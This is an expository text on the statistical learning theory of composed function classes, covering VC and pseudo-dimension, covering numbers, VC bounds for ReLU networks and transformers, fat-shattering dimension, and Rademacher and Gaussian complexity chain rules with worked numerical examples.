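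Pseudo-dimension misses this because its definition fixes the levels yᵢ before varying the function, while a threshold head lets the level vary with the function. *An Introduction to Permutation Processes* (Han, 2024) calls a class VC-subgraph if its pseudo-dimension is finite, and VC-major if the sets {x : φ(x) ≥ t}, over all φ in the class and all t, have finite VC dimension. Threshold heads require the VC-major property, and a class can have either property without the other. The nested functions are VC-subgraph only. The class of all nondecreasing functions from the line to [0, 1] is VC-major only. Its pseudo-dimension is infinite, but thresholding any of its functions gives a half-line, and half-lines have VC dimension 1.

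### Counting tables only approximately

We can also treat two tables as the same if they are close. For m given inputs, consider the smallest set of functions from the class such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them on those inputs. The covering number at accuracy ε is the largest size this set can have over all choices of m inputs. It can be small even when the number of tables is infinite. For example, if w and x are between 0 and 1, every function wx is within 0.01 of one whose weight is among the fifty values 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99.

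Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, asked whether small covering numbers for Φ and G imply a small covering number for G∘Φ. They do if the features take only finitely many values. We can then count two feature values as close only when they are equal, so the covering number N₁ of Φ is the number of tables. The covering number of G∘Φ is at most N₁ times that of G on mN₁ points. These points are the rows of all the tables together, because the proof uses the same list of heads for every table. With a separate list for each table, m points would be enough, and we would get the product rule with approximate outputs again.

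For real-valued features, small covers of the features and the head do not guarantee a small cover of the composed class. In the simplest example, the features are wx, with w and x between 0 and 1, and the only head is g(y) = 1/y. At x = 0.5, the weights 0.01 and 0.001 give the features 0.005 and 0.0005, which are less than 0.005 apart, but the head turns them into 200 and 2,000. For any finite list of weights and any accuracy ε, a small enough weight gives an output more than ε above every output on the list. The covering number of the composed class is therefore infinite at every accuracy, even though a few functions cover the features and one function covers the head.

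This example causes no problem for classification. Since 1/y is decreasing on this range, the composed functions 1/(wx) still have pseudo-dimension 1, and thresholding them gives half-lines. The example does cause a problem when the loss depends on the size of the output, as squared error does. It also shows that a finite pseudo-dimension does not guarantee a finite covering number. Han proves a theorem of Dudley and Pollard that a class with finite pseudo-dimension has a covering number polynomial in 1/ε, provided the class has an envelope, a function of finite average size that bounds every function in the class. The class 1/(wx) has no envelope, because its values at each x grow without limit as w shrinks.

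Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's other example does affect classification. Φ contains every function that stays within 0.001 of the identity, so the identity alone covers Φ at accuracy 0.001. The heads are thresholds, which produce only m+1 labelings of m distinct points. But for any labeling of m distinct inputs between 0 and 0.001, some feature map in Φ moves the inputs labeled 1 up by 0.001, to 0.001 or more, and the inputs labeled 0 down by 0.001, to 0 or less. A threshold at 0.0005 then labels every input correctly. The composed class therefore produces all 2^m labelings. Any two of these differ by 1 on at least one input, so the covering number is at least 2^m at any accuracy below 1.

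Replacing 0.001 by a smaller number doesn't help, because we can move the inputs closer together. A threshold can turn any difference between features, however small, into a difference of 1 in the output, so a cover of the features at one accuracy gives no information about labels. One fix is to limit how steep the heads can be. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani propose another, adding a little random noise between the feature network and the head. Neither is necessary if the features come from a sufficiently simple formula, as they do in most networks.

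### Counting sign patterns instead of tables

In the sine example, the label of a fixed input x is the sign of sin(wx), which flips infinitely often as w runs along the real line. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in w has at most d zeros, so its sign changes at most d times. If the score of each of m inputs is a polynomial of degree at most d in w, the m scores have at most md zeros between them. These zeros cut the line into at most md + 1 intervals, and no label changes inside an interval.

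Warren's theorem, from 1968, extends this to any number of parameters. In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, m polynomials of degree at most d in W ≤ m variables have at most

2(2emd/W)^W

different sign patterns. This has the same shape as Sauer's lemma, with the number of parameters W in place of the VC dimension. The degree appears only inside the bracket, so doubling it adds at most W bits to the count.

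The variables in these polynomials are the parameters, and the inputs are held constant. We can therefore put the weights of φ and g into one list of W numbers and count the labelings directly, without counting the feature tables, of which there may be infinitely many.

Like a threshold unit, a ReLU (rectified linear unit) adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. It outputs this total if the total is positive, and 0 otherwise. Because each unit switches between two formulas, the score of a ReLU network is not a polynomial in its parameters. But if we know which units are on for each of the m inputs, the score on each input becomes a polynomial. Each layer multiplies what it receives by one more weight, so after L layers the degree is at most L.

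Bartlett and colleagues therefore cut the parameter space, one layer at a time, into regions where no switch changes. Let kᵢ be the number of units in the i-th layer, and let Wᵢ be the total number of weights and constants in layers 1 to i.

In the first layer, each unit's total on each input is a polynomial of degree 1 in W₁ parameters. By Warren's theorem, these mk₁ polynomials have at most 2(2emk₁/W₁)^{W₁} sign patterns, and each pattern defines one region.

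Inside any one of these regions, every first-layer switch keeps the same setting. The totals in the second layer are then polynomials of degree 2 in W₂ parameters, because they depend on the weights of the first layer as well as those of the second. A second use of Warren's theorem cuts each region into at most 2(2emk₂·2/W₂)^{W₂} smaller ones. We continue in the same way up to the last layer, where the totals are the scores themselves and their signs are the labels. Multiplying everything together gives

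Π_{G∘Φ}(m) ≤ the product over i = 1, …, L of 2(2em·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ)^{Wᵢ}.

This is again a product, with one factor per layer where Baum and Haussler's has one per unit. Each factor counts regions of parameter space instead of labelings by a unit.

### Why early weights count more than once

Shattering m points requires 2^m labelings. Solving for m, as for threshold networks, gives

VC(G∘Φ) ≤ L + (W₁ + … + W_L) · log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)), where R = k₁ + 2k₂ + … + Lk_L,

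for networks with more than two units. The main factor is the sum W₁ + … + W_L. A weight in the first layer is part of every Wᵢ, so the sum includes it L times. A weight in the last layer is part of W_L only, so the sum includes it once. In general, the sum counts each weight once for its own layer and once for every layer above it.

If the head is the last layer, each of its weights counts once, and each weight in the feature map counts between two and L times. Bartlett and colleagues call the average number of times a weight counts the effective depth L̄, which lies between 1 and L, so the sum equals L̄W. For ten layers with 1,000 weights each, the sum is 55,000 and the effective depth is 5.5. Adding 1,000 weights to the head would raise the sum by 1,000, but adding them to the first layer would raise it by 10,000.

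Since L̄ is at most L, and R is at most a power of W, the bound is O(WL log W).

This repetition does not occur in threshold networks. Once we know whether a threshold unit is on or off, its output is fixed at 1 or 0 and no longer depends on any weights. The weighted sums in the next layer then depend only on that layer's own weights, so each weight counts once, and the bound returns to Baum and Haussler's O(W log U), where U is the number of units.

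For the network with ten inputs, five hidden units and 61 weights, the exponents in Warren's bound add up to 61 when the hidden units are threshold units, and the network can shatter at most 490 points. Sauer's lemma gave a somewhat tighter limit of 414. If the hidden units are ReLUs, the exponents are 55 for the first layer and 61 for the second, for a total of 116, and Warren's limit rises to 939.

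### Does depth really add capacity?

Some networks have a VC dimension that does grow with depth, which they achieve by extracting the digits of their own weights. This suggests that the repeated counting isn't just a weakness of the proof. The upper bound alone couldn't settle this, because it doesn't show that early weights are more powerful.

Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, built a network from threshold units and linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs unchanged. The network stores s numbers, each with s binary digits after the point. An input is a pair (x, y) of whole numbers from 1 to s, and the output is the x-th digit of the y-th stored number. We can choose all the digits freely, so the network shatters the set of all s² pairs.

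The first part of the network selects the y-th number, and the next part reads that number's binary digits in turn. A threshold unit tests whether the number is at least ½, which gives the first digit. A linear unit then doubles the number and subtracts that digit, which brings the next digit to the front. The whole network has 19s − 13 weights, so with s = 100 it shatters 10,000 points using 1,887 weights. In Maass's threshold network, by contrast, the VC dimension exceeds the total number of connections only once there are about 275 billion connections.

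This requires both kinds of unit. A network of only linear units has a VC dimension of at most W, its number of weights, and a network of only threshold units has one of order at most W log W. The threshold units extract the digits, but each outputs only a single bit, so linear units are needed to carry the rest of the number from one layer to the next.

Bartlett and colleagues used the same principle to build a ReLU network that reads r digits at a time. A block of five layers divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts, finds the part that contains the number, and passes on the remaining digits. Each block uses about (11 + r)·2^r weights. If r is half of log₂(W/L), the blocks use only a small share of the W weights, and the rest can store numbers. The network can then store on the order of W numbers, each with on the order of L log(W/L) digits. So there is a constant C such that,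 whenever W > CL > C², some ReLU network with at most W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at least WL log(W/L)/C.

The stored numbers are weights in the first layer, where the upper bound counts them most often. This supports the idea that early weights contribute more, but doesn't prove it for every arrangement of the layers.

The two bounds put the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network between WL log(W/L) and WL log W, up to constants. These have the same order when L is below W^0.99, which covers any network in practice. Reading binary digits cannot narrow the remaining gap. As a whole number runs from 0 to 2^m − 1, its last binary digit changes 2^m − 1 times. As a function of one input, a ReLU network's output can bend at most about (CW/L)^L times, for some constant C, so the network can read the last digit only if m is O(L log(W/L)). The sine head has no such limit because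 it changes sign infinitely often.

Other units give other rates. If the units square their totals, the degree can double with each layer, and its logarithm adds another factor of L. The sigmoid 1/(1+e^(−z)) is not piecewise polynomial, so Warren's theorem does not apply. Koiran and Sontag showed that sigmoid networks can reach order W², and they cite an upper bound of order W⁴ by Karpinski and Macintyre.

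| Units | Largest VC dimension with W weights and L layers, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Linear | at most W |
| Threshold | W log W |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear units | between WL log(W/L) and WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | between WL log(W/L) and WL² + WL log W |
| Sigmoid | between W² (for deep networks) and W⁴ |

### Transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads a sequence of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Besides ReLU layers, it has attention layers that move information between positions. For each position, an attention unit scores that position and every earlier one, then combines the values stored at these positions, giving more weight to positions with higher scores.

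*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) extends the region count to transformers with hard attention, in which an attention unit uses only the position with the highest score, or the average of the positions that tie for highest. The unit is therefore another kind of switch, set by the signs of the differences between scores. Inside a region where all earlier switches are constant, these differences are polynomials in the weights.

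For each input, one attention unit has T positions to serve, and up to about T²/2 pairs of scores to compare for each, so it makes on the order of T³ comparisons. A layer has at most of order W such units. On m inputs, this gives on the order of mWT³ polynomials per layer, far more than the ReLUs contribute. But the number of polynomials appears in Warren's theorem only inside the bracket, so T³ turns into 3 log T when we take logarithms. Over L layers, the VC dimension is

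O(LW log(TW)).

The length of the sequence therefore has only a small effect. Going from a thousand tokens to a million doubles log T.

Yang and colleagues show that the dependence on log T is necessary by constructing a transformer that shatters on the order of LW log T inputs. Its sequence serves as a lookup table in which the positions before the last one hold every possible pattern of B bits, where B is log₂(T−1) rounded down. To label B inputs in a given way, the network needs only to find the position whose pattern matches those labels. The weights store lists of such positions, with each list of L positions packed into one real number as its digits in base 2T. Each layer looks up one position and then shifts the next one to the front. This is the same method as reading binary digits, except that each digit carries about log₂ T bits. Combined with the ReLU construction, this transformer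 gives a lower bound of order LW log(TW/L), which nearly matches the upper bound.

The same method covers transformers that write T′ intermediate tokens before they answer, which is a form of repeated composition. Suppose the training data include the intermediate tokens, and the learner picks any transformer in the class that reproduces all of them. To keep the probability of a wrong final answer to at most ε, the learner needs on the order of LW log((T+T′)W)/ε examples, apart from a factor of log(1/ε) and a term for the confidence level. Putting the one-step bound into Joshi and colleagues' general theorem would add a factor of log T′.

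These results do not cover softmax attention, which transformers use in practice. Softmax gives every position a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so there is no switch to hold constant and the output is not a polynomial in the parameters in any region. Yang and colleagues point out that softmax can imitate a sigmoid, so it raises the same difficulties.

*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for the softmax case by replacing Warren's theorem with a theorem of Khovanskii about equations that contain exponentials. Khovanskii's theorem limits the number of separate pieces in the solution set, and the logarithm of this limit grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Softmax attention uses about one exponential for each pair of the T positions, or about T² in all, so a transformer of fixed size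 has VC dimension O(T⁴).

The true rate may be much lower. The best lower bound of Dooley and colleagues is of order T. It comes from a transformer that can compute any yes/no function of the number of ones in a string of T bits, but only if the position encoding can change with the function. Yang and colleagues keep that encoding fixed, so this lower bound doesn't show that softmax is richer than hard attention. The upper bound does show that no transformer of fixed size can read the k-th binary digit of an input number if k grows faster than T⁴. So even with softmax and exact real arithmetic, the network cannot make full use of the infinitely many digits in a real number.

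### A linear head on linear features

In the examples so far, having infinitely many tables either made the composed class rich or forced us to count in another way. With linear features, it does no harm.

Let the inputs have d coordinates, and let the feature map multiply them by a matrix A with k rows, which gives k features. The head computes w·z + b from the features z and outputs the sign. The score of an input x is

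w·(Ax) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + b.

This is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the classifier is a halfspace in the original d coordinates. Any halfspace can arise in this way, even from a single feature. The composed class therefore has VC dimension d + 1 for every k ≥ 1. (This is for one head. If several linear heads share the features, k matters again.)

With d = 10 and k = 1,000, the classifier has 11,001 adjustable numbers but a VC dimension of only 11. Counting parameters would greatly overestimate the VC dimension, and so would adding the dimensions of the features and the head, since a linear head on 1,000 features already has VC dimension 1,001. Warren's theorem also gives too large a bound, because the scores are polynomials of degree 2 in 11,001 variables and the theorem does not account for the many pairs of A and w that define the same halfspace.

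At the other extreme, k = 1, adding the dimensions overestimates the classifier's VC dimension by only 1. The head is a threshold in either direction, with VC dimension 2, and the feature a·x has pseudo-dimension 10 because a has ten coordinates to learn. The sum is 12, while the true value is 11. If a were fixed, the classifier would have VC dimension at most 2.

The VC dimension stays low because all the scores belong to one small vector space of functions. Han proves that if the scores form a vector space of dimension D, the classifiers they define have VC dimension at most D. For linear scores with a constant, D is d + 1. The same argument works for some nonlinear features. If each feature is the square of a linear function, (aᵢ·x)², then every score is a quadratic form in x plus a constant, and these form a space of dimension d(d+1)/2 + 1. For ten inputs that is 56, however many features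 there are. ReLU features have no such limit, because each new unit can add a bend in a new place, so no space of fixed dimension contains all the scores.

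## Bounds from smoothness and weight size

The earlier counting arguments fail for real-valued features because a threshold can give opposite labels to features that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Counting sign patterns avoids this problem for networks built from polynomials, but the resulting bounds grow with the number of weights. If we instead limit how quickly the head's output can change as the features change, we get bounds that depend mainly on the size of the weights. Some of these bounds barely depend on the number of weights.

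A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The head w·z + b is Lipschitz with L = ‖w‖, the length of its weight vector. A threshold is not Lipschitz for any L, and neither is the head 1/y near zero, which gave an infinite covering number.

The predicted label changes abruptly when the score crosses zero, so these bounds work with the score instead. For classification, we use a loss that is 1 when the score is on the wrong side of zero and falls linearly to 0 as the score reaches a margin γ on the right side. This loss is never smaller than the classification error, and it is 1/γ-Lipschitz in the score.

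### Covering a composition

For now, let a cover at accuracy ε be a list of functions that comes within ε of every member of the class at every input, not only on a given sample, and let N(ε) be the length of the shortest such list. Suppose every head in G is L-Lipschitz. Take a cover of Φ at accuracy ε/(2L), and a cover of G at accuracy ε/2 that is valid on the whole feature space. Given φ and g, let φ′ and g′ be the nearest functions on the two lists. Then for every input x,

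|g(φ(x)) − g′(φ′(x))| ≤ |g(φ(x)) − g(φ′(x))| + |g(φ′(x)) − g′(φ′(x))| ≤ L·ε/(2L) + ε/2 = ε.

The pairs g′∘φ′ therefore cover G∘Φ at accuracy ε. The sizes of the two lists multiply, so their logarithms add:

ln N_{G∘Φ}(ε) ≤ ln N_Φ(ε/(2L)) + ln N_G(ε/2).

For example, let the features be wx and the heads |z − b|, with w, x and b all between 0 and 1. The heads are 1-Lipschitz, and changing b by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01 at every z. As before, fifty values of w cover the features to within 0.01, and fifty values of b do the same for the heads. The 2,500 combinations therefore cover every function |wx − b| to within 0.02.

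A finite list gives a guarantee in the same way as a finite class. Suppose the loss is the distance between the output and a target between 0 and 1. Moving to the nearest function on the list changes the training loss and the population loss by at most ε each, and Hoeffding's inequality handles the N functions on the list. With probability at least 1−δ, every gap in the class is at most

2ε + √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

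With n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the list of 2,500 functions gives a bound of 0.064. A list that is ten times as accurate has 250,000 functions but lowers the bound to 0.032, because the number of functions, N, appears only inside the logarithm.

This list works for every input at once, but many classes have small covers only on a finite sample. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) handles such classes by extending the proof of the VC bound. After the random swaps with the imaginary sample, the proof replaces each function with the nearest one on the list and adds up the failure probabilities over the list.

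For the composition rule, we can again cover G separately for each φ′ instead of using a single cover for the whole feature space. We need the Lipschitz condition only for the step from φ to φ′.

### Measuring features through the heads

The constant L is the slope of the steepest head in its steepest direction, so using it can require a finer cover than necessary in other directions. Suppose the heads are a·z₁ + 0.001·b·z₂, with a and b between −1 and 1. Then L is about 1, and the rule requires equally accurate covers of both features, even though changing z₂ by 1 changes the output by at most 0.001.

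Baxter avoids this waste by measuring the distance between two feature maps through the heads. We take the largest difference in loss that any head in G can produce between φ and φ′ at each input, and average over the inputs. If we cover Φ at accuracy ε₁ in this distance and G at accuracy ε₂, the triangle inequality gives a cover of G∘Φ at accuracy ε₁ + ε₂, and L no longer appears. If the heads and the loss are Lipschitz, the new distance is at most a constant times the ordinary one.

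This does not help with steep heads. If two feature maps give slightly different values at an input, some threshold lies between them, so their distance at that input is 1. The composition rule still holds, but the covering number of Φ can be very large.

### Several features under one smooth head

The fat-shattering dimension, fat_γ, is an analogue of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. It is the pseudo-dimension with a required margin γ. If the inputs x₁, …, xₘ have levels r₁, …, rₘ, then for each subset of the inputs, the class must contain a function that is at least rᵢ + γ at every xᵢ in the subset and at most rᵢ − γ at every other xᵢ.

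The nondecreasing functions from the line to [0, 1] have infinite pseudo-dimension, but they can shatter only finitely many points with a margin γ > 0. To shatter x₁ < x₂ at levels r₁ and r₂, the class must contain a function that is at least r₁ + γ at x₁ and at most r₂ − γ at x₂. Since this function cannot decrease, r₂ must be at least r₁ + 2γ. The levels for m shattered points, with their margins, must all fit between 0 and 1, so m is at most 1/(2γ). With γ = 0.05, the largest set the class shatters has ten points.

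*Bounding the Fat Shattering Dimension of a Composition Function Class* (Duan, 2011) bounds the dimension of a class built by combining k feature classes through one fixed continuous head. Mathematicians already knew that the composed class has finite fat-shattering dimension at every margin γ if the k classes do, but they had no estimate of its size. Duan covers each class, multiplies the sizes of the covers, and converts the result back into a dimension. Because Duan measures error by Euclidean distance, an error of ε in the whole list of features allows only ε/√k in each. With 100 features, each cover must therefore be at least ten times as accurate. For nondecreasing functions, the fat-shattering dimension grows tenfold when the margin is ten times smaller.

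Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, removed this dependence for heads such as the maximum, the median and the mean. The output of such a head changes by at most the largest change in any one feature, so every feature can use the same accuracy, whatever k is. If all feature values are between −R and R, the composed dimension is at most the sum of the feature dimensions at a margin proportional to γ, times ln(LRk/γ) raised to a power slightly above 1.

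With limits on the weights, the number of input coordinates can drop out altogether. Let each feature be w·x + b with ‖w‖ and |b| at most R, and let the inputs have length at most 1. Attias and Kontorovich show that an L-Lipschitz head on k such features gives

fat_γ ≤ C·L²R²·k ln k / γ²,

where C is a constant and L refers to the largest change in any one feature. Without a limit on the weights, scaling them up can create any margin. The maximum of k such functions on d ≥ 4 coordinates then has a dimension of order dk log k for every γ, which is also the VC dimension of unions of k halfspaces.

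### A mistake in earlier composition claims

Attias and Kontorovich explain why a 2019 proof by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour failed. The proof was meant to extend the bound for yes/no features to general features under a maximum, with fat_γ in place of the VC dimension. The claimed bound was 2 log(3k) times the sum of the dimensions.

The proof first subtracts the levels rᵢ from the features, so that every level becomes 0. It then replaces each feature value by 1 if it is at least γ, by 0 if it is at most −γ, and by a blank if it is in between. If we fill in the blanks, we have ordinary yes/no features and can use the product rule. The 2019 proof assumed that we can always fill the blanks without raising the VC dimension. Yann Guermeur pointed out the mistake, and Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran later found classes that have VC dimension 1 with the blanks but infinite VC dimension once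 the blanks are filled, however we fill them.

What remains true is weaker. On m points, we can fill the blanks of a class of dimension d so that it produces at most m^(5d log₂ m) labelings. The exponent now grows with m, whereas in Sauer's lemma it is just d. If D is the sum of the feature dimensions, shattering m points requires 2^m ≤ m^(5D log₂ m), which leads to

fat_γ ≤ 25·D·ln²(90D).

For ten features of dimension 10, this is about 207,000, although Attias and Kontorovich did not try to reduce the constants. They believe the correct order is dk log k, at least for the maximum, but leave this as an open problem.

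They trace two other errors to the same mistake of replacing real values by labels and overlooking how much richer the labels could be. In a 2018 manuscript, Kontorovich tried to prove the bound for functions with limited weights by replacing each function with its sign. But the signs can shatter many points that the functions cannot shatter with a margin, and in high dimensions they always do. In a 2019 lemma, Hanneke and Kontorovich wrongly assumed that a large margin was available on a shattered set.

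### Complexity as the ability to fit noise

Covers describe a class at one accuracy at a time. Rademacher complexity summarises it in a single number. On a sample x₁, …, xₙ, it is the average over independent random signs σᵢ of

the largest value of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n over all f in the class.

On two inputs, a class with one function has Rademacher complexity 0, because its products with the random signs average to zero. A class with the two constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity 1/2. When the two signs are equal, which happens half the time, one of the functions matches both, and when they differ, each function's products with the signs average to zero. A class with all four labelings has complexity 1, because one of its functions always matches both signs.

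Gaussian complexity replaces the random signs in Rademacher complexity with independent standard normal variables. For the two constant functions, it is 0.56. In general, Rademacher complexity is at most √(π/2) times Gaussian complexity, and Gaussian complexity can be larger than Rademacher complexity by a factor of order √(log n).

Both complexities can be small for functions with many parameters. For the linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B and ‖x‖ ≤ 1, the w that best fits the random signs σᵢ points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ. The average length of this sum is at most √n, so the Rademacher complexity is at most B/√n, however many coordinates x has.

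*A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes* (Maurer, 2014) gives the corresponding guarantee for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1−δ, every gap is at most √(2π) times the Gaussian complexity of the losses, plus √(9 ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

### Why the complexities do not simply add

A fixed L-Lipschitz head multiplies the complexity of real-valued features by at most L. If training also chooses the head, adding the complexity of the heads on one table of features can fail completely to give a valid bound, as the following example shows.

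Let Φ contain two feature maps. The first, φ₀, sends all n inputs to the origin, and the second, φ₁, sends the i-th input to the i-th unit vector eᵢ in Rⁿ. For every pattern of n signs, let G contain a 1-Lipschitz head that is 0 at the origin and ±0.7 at e₁, …, eₙ, with the signs given by the pattern. Such heads exist because the values at two unit vectors differ by at most 1.4, and the vectors are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart.

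For n = 10,000, the complexity of Φ is about 0.004, because two feature maps can fit very little noise. On the table of φ₀, every head outputs 0, so the heads have complexity 0. But with φ₁, for any choice of signs, some head outputs values of ±0.7 with those signs, so the composed class has Rademacher complexity 0.7 for every n.

The sum must therefore account for the heads on the worst table. Even then, a proof by contraction is incomplete, because contraction applies to one head fixed before the noise is drawn, and here the best head can depend on both the noise and the feature map.

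### Maurer's chain rule

Maurer found a bound that separates the two parts. Write each table of features on the sample as one long vector y, and let Y be the set of tables that Φ produces. Let Γ(Y) be n times the Gaussian complexity, which is the average over the noise of the largest inner product between the noise and a table. For any table y₀ in Y,

Γ(G(Y)) ≤ C₁·L·Γ(Y) + C₂·Δ(Y)·R(G) + Γ(G(y₀)),

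where C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on the classes.

The first term is the complexity of the features, and the heads affect it only through L. The last term is the complexity of the heads on one table.

The middle term accounts for how the heads' outputs change from one table to another. Δ(Y) is the largest distance between two tables. R(G) is defined using pairs of tables. For a pair y and y′, each head g produces a difference g(y) − g(y′). The pair's ratio is the largest inner product between the noise and any of these differences, averaged over the noise and divided by the distance between y and y′. R(G) is the largest ratio over all pairs.

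In the unit-vector example, the first term is of order √n, and the last is zero if y₀ is the table of φ₀. The distance between the two tables is √n and R(G) is 0.56√n, so the middle term is 0.56n, ignoring its constant. Dividing by n gives 0.56, which is the Gaussian complexity of the composed class.

The proof treats the best score that any head can achieve against the noise as a random quantity attached to each table. The difference between these scores at y and y′ is at most

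Z = the largest inner product of the noise with g(y) − g(y′).

A small change in the noise changes Z by at most L‖y − y′‖ times the size of that change. Z therefore exceeds its average by s with probability at most exp(−s²/(2L²‖y − y′‖²)), and the average is at most R(G)‖y − y′‖. Apart from a factor that depends on R(G)/L, large differences are as rare as for ordinary Gaussian noise on the tables. A theorem of Michel Talagrand then bounds the expected maximum over all tables in terms of Γ(Y) and a multiple of Δ(Y).

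Talagrand's theorem also makes C₁ and C₂ large, which Maurer calls a major shortcoming. R(G) can be hard to estimate too. For a finite class of heads, it is at most L√(2 ln|G|), or about 5.3L for a million heads. For an infinite class, we need another argument.

Maurer gives one for kernel machines, which apply linear functions after a fixed nonlinear map into a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. The features are k kernel functions with total norm B₁. The head is a Gaussian-kernel function of width w and norm at most B₂. Both L and R(G) are then at most B₂/w, and the Gaussian complexity of the composed class is at most

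(B₂/√n) · ((B₁/w)(C₁√k + 2C₂) + 1).

The bound grows only like the square root of the number of features, even though both layers use infinite-dimensional maps.

### More usable chain rules

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replaced R(G) by the ordinary Gaussian complexity of the heads on the worst table. They needed the rule for several tasks that share features. For a single task, their bound implies

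complexity of G∘Φ ≤ 256·[M/n² + ln n·(L·(complexity of Φ) + (worst-table complexity of G))],

where M bounds the size of the scores. Researchers have already bounded both complexities for many classes, and we can insert those bounds directly. The price is the factor ln n.

The rule is more useful for showing how a bound scales with the number of examples, n, than for calculating its value. If the two complexities inside the bracket add up to 2/√n, the right-hand side falls below 1 only when n reaches about 88 million.

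*A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes* (Chu and Raginsky, 2023) proves a version of Maurer's rule for random signs. Converting Maurer's rule to signs would add a logarithmic factor. The difficulty is that a set of tables can have small Rademacher complexity either because its Gaussian complexity is small or because the absolute values in each table have a small sum.

A theorem of Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała shows that a mixture of these two reasons is always enough, because every table is the sum of a table with a small absolute sum and a table from a set S with small Gaussian complexity. Removing the first part changes the outputs of an L-Lipschitz head by at most L times that part's absolute sum. Chu and Raginsky then apply Maurer's argument to S. Their bound has the same three terms as Maurer's, except that the middle term uses S instead of the original tables.

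If the head can be any L-Lipschitz function of k features with bounded outputs, the heads' contribution to the Rademacher complexity shrinks like 1/√n for one feature, (log n)/√n for two, and n^(−1/k) for more than two, where n is the number of training examples. With ten features, halving this contribution takes 1,024 times as many examples. A class of smooth heads can still be very rich, so the rule requires limits on both the heads' steepness and the complexity of their class, G.

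### Multiplying weight norms through the layers

We can apply the composition rule repeatedly to a network, treating the layers above each layer as its head. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by a matrix Wᵢ and then applies a 1-Lipschitz function, such as a ReLU, to each coordinate. The spectral norm sᵢ of Wᵢ is the largest factor by which Wᵢ can lengthen a vector. The layers above layer i have a Lipschitz constant of at most s_{i+1}·…·s_T, where T is the number of layers. An error in the first layer can grow by the product of all the later norms, so the first layer's cover must be more accurate by the same factor.

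Peter Bartlett used the same idea in 1996 to bound the capacity of networks by the size of their weights. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani list a later textbook bound of this kind for sigmoid networks. Let V be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit. For one output and d inputs, the logarithm of the covering number is of order

(1/ε)^(2T) · (2V)^(T²+T) · log(2d).

The bound is a product of one factor per layer, ((2V)/ε)², ((2V)²/ε)² and so on up to ((2V)^T/ε)², times the logarithm of the number of inputs. It does not depend on the number of hidden units, but it grows steeply with depth. With V = 2 and ε = 0.1, the product of the layer factors, before multiplying by the logarithm, is about 4 × 10⁷ for two layers and about 10²⁰ for four.

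In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky reduced the dependence on the norms to one squared product. In the form that Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani give, the logarithm of the covering number is of order

(‖X‖² ln(w²)/ε²) · (s₁·…·s_T)² · ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_T/s_T)^(2/3))³.

Here ‖X‖ measures the size of the inputs, w is the largest width of any layer, and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors entering the units of layer i. The width appears directly only in a logarithm, but bᵢ can also grow with width. If a layer has 250 units with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, then sᵢ = 1, so the layer doesn't stretch its inputs, but bᵢ = 250. For four such layers, the last factor is 4 million.

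A 2018 result by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir removes the width from bounds of this type, provided that suitable norms are limited. Tripuraneni and colleagues use it for networks of K layers with tanh units, where M(k) is the largest sum of absolute weights entering a unit in layer k. For inputs of size at most 1 and a single output feature, the Gaussian complexity is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

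√K · M(1)·…·M(K) / √n.

Outside the product, the bound now depends on depth only through √K, but the product can still be huge. If we ignore constants and logarithms, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes the following numbers of examples.

| Layers | Norm 1 per layer | Norm 1.1 per layer | Norm 2 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1,300 | 512,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 6,700 | 1 billion |
| 20 | 2,000 | 91,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

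The product of the norms can greatly exaggerate how much the network stretches its inputs, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged.

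### Adding noise between the parts

Some useful heads have no small Lipschitz constant. A sigmoid unit with large weights, for example, is close to a threshold function. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani therefore leave the head unchanged and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its input features.

With the noise added, a feature map assigns each input a probability distribution instead of a single point. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If two feature vectors are a distance r apart, the total variation distance between their noisy versions is at most r/(2σ).

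No head, however steep, can increase this distance, because any event about its output is also an event about its input (the data processing inequality). The probability that a yes/no head outputs 1 therefore changes by at most r/(2σ), so even a threshold, averaged over the noise, is Lipschitz with constant 1/(2σ).

This resolves the earlier example, where feature maps moved inputs by up to 0.001 and a threshold turned those movements into arbitrary labels. Any two of those maps differ by at most 0.002 at each input. With σ = 0.01, switching between them changes the probability of either label by at most 0.1, so the threshold can no longer separate the inputs reliably.

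Covers in total variation distance compose without a Lipschitz constant. If we cover the noisy features at accuracy ε and the heads at accuracy ε′, the pairs cover the composed class at accuracy ε + ε′. The cover of the heads must work for distributions as inputs, not only for points. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani construct such covers for layers of sigmoid units with noise before and after them, without limiting the weights. They combine the layers into a bound for the network's average output over the noise. The construction requires units with bounded outputs, so it does not directly apply to ReLU networks.

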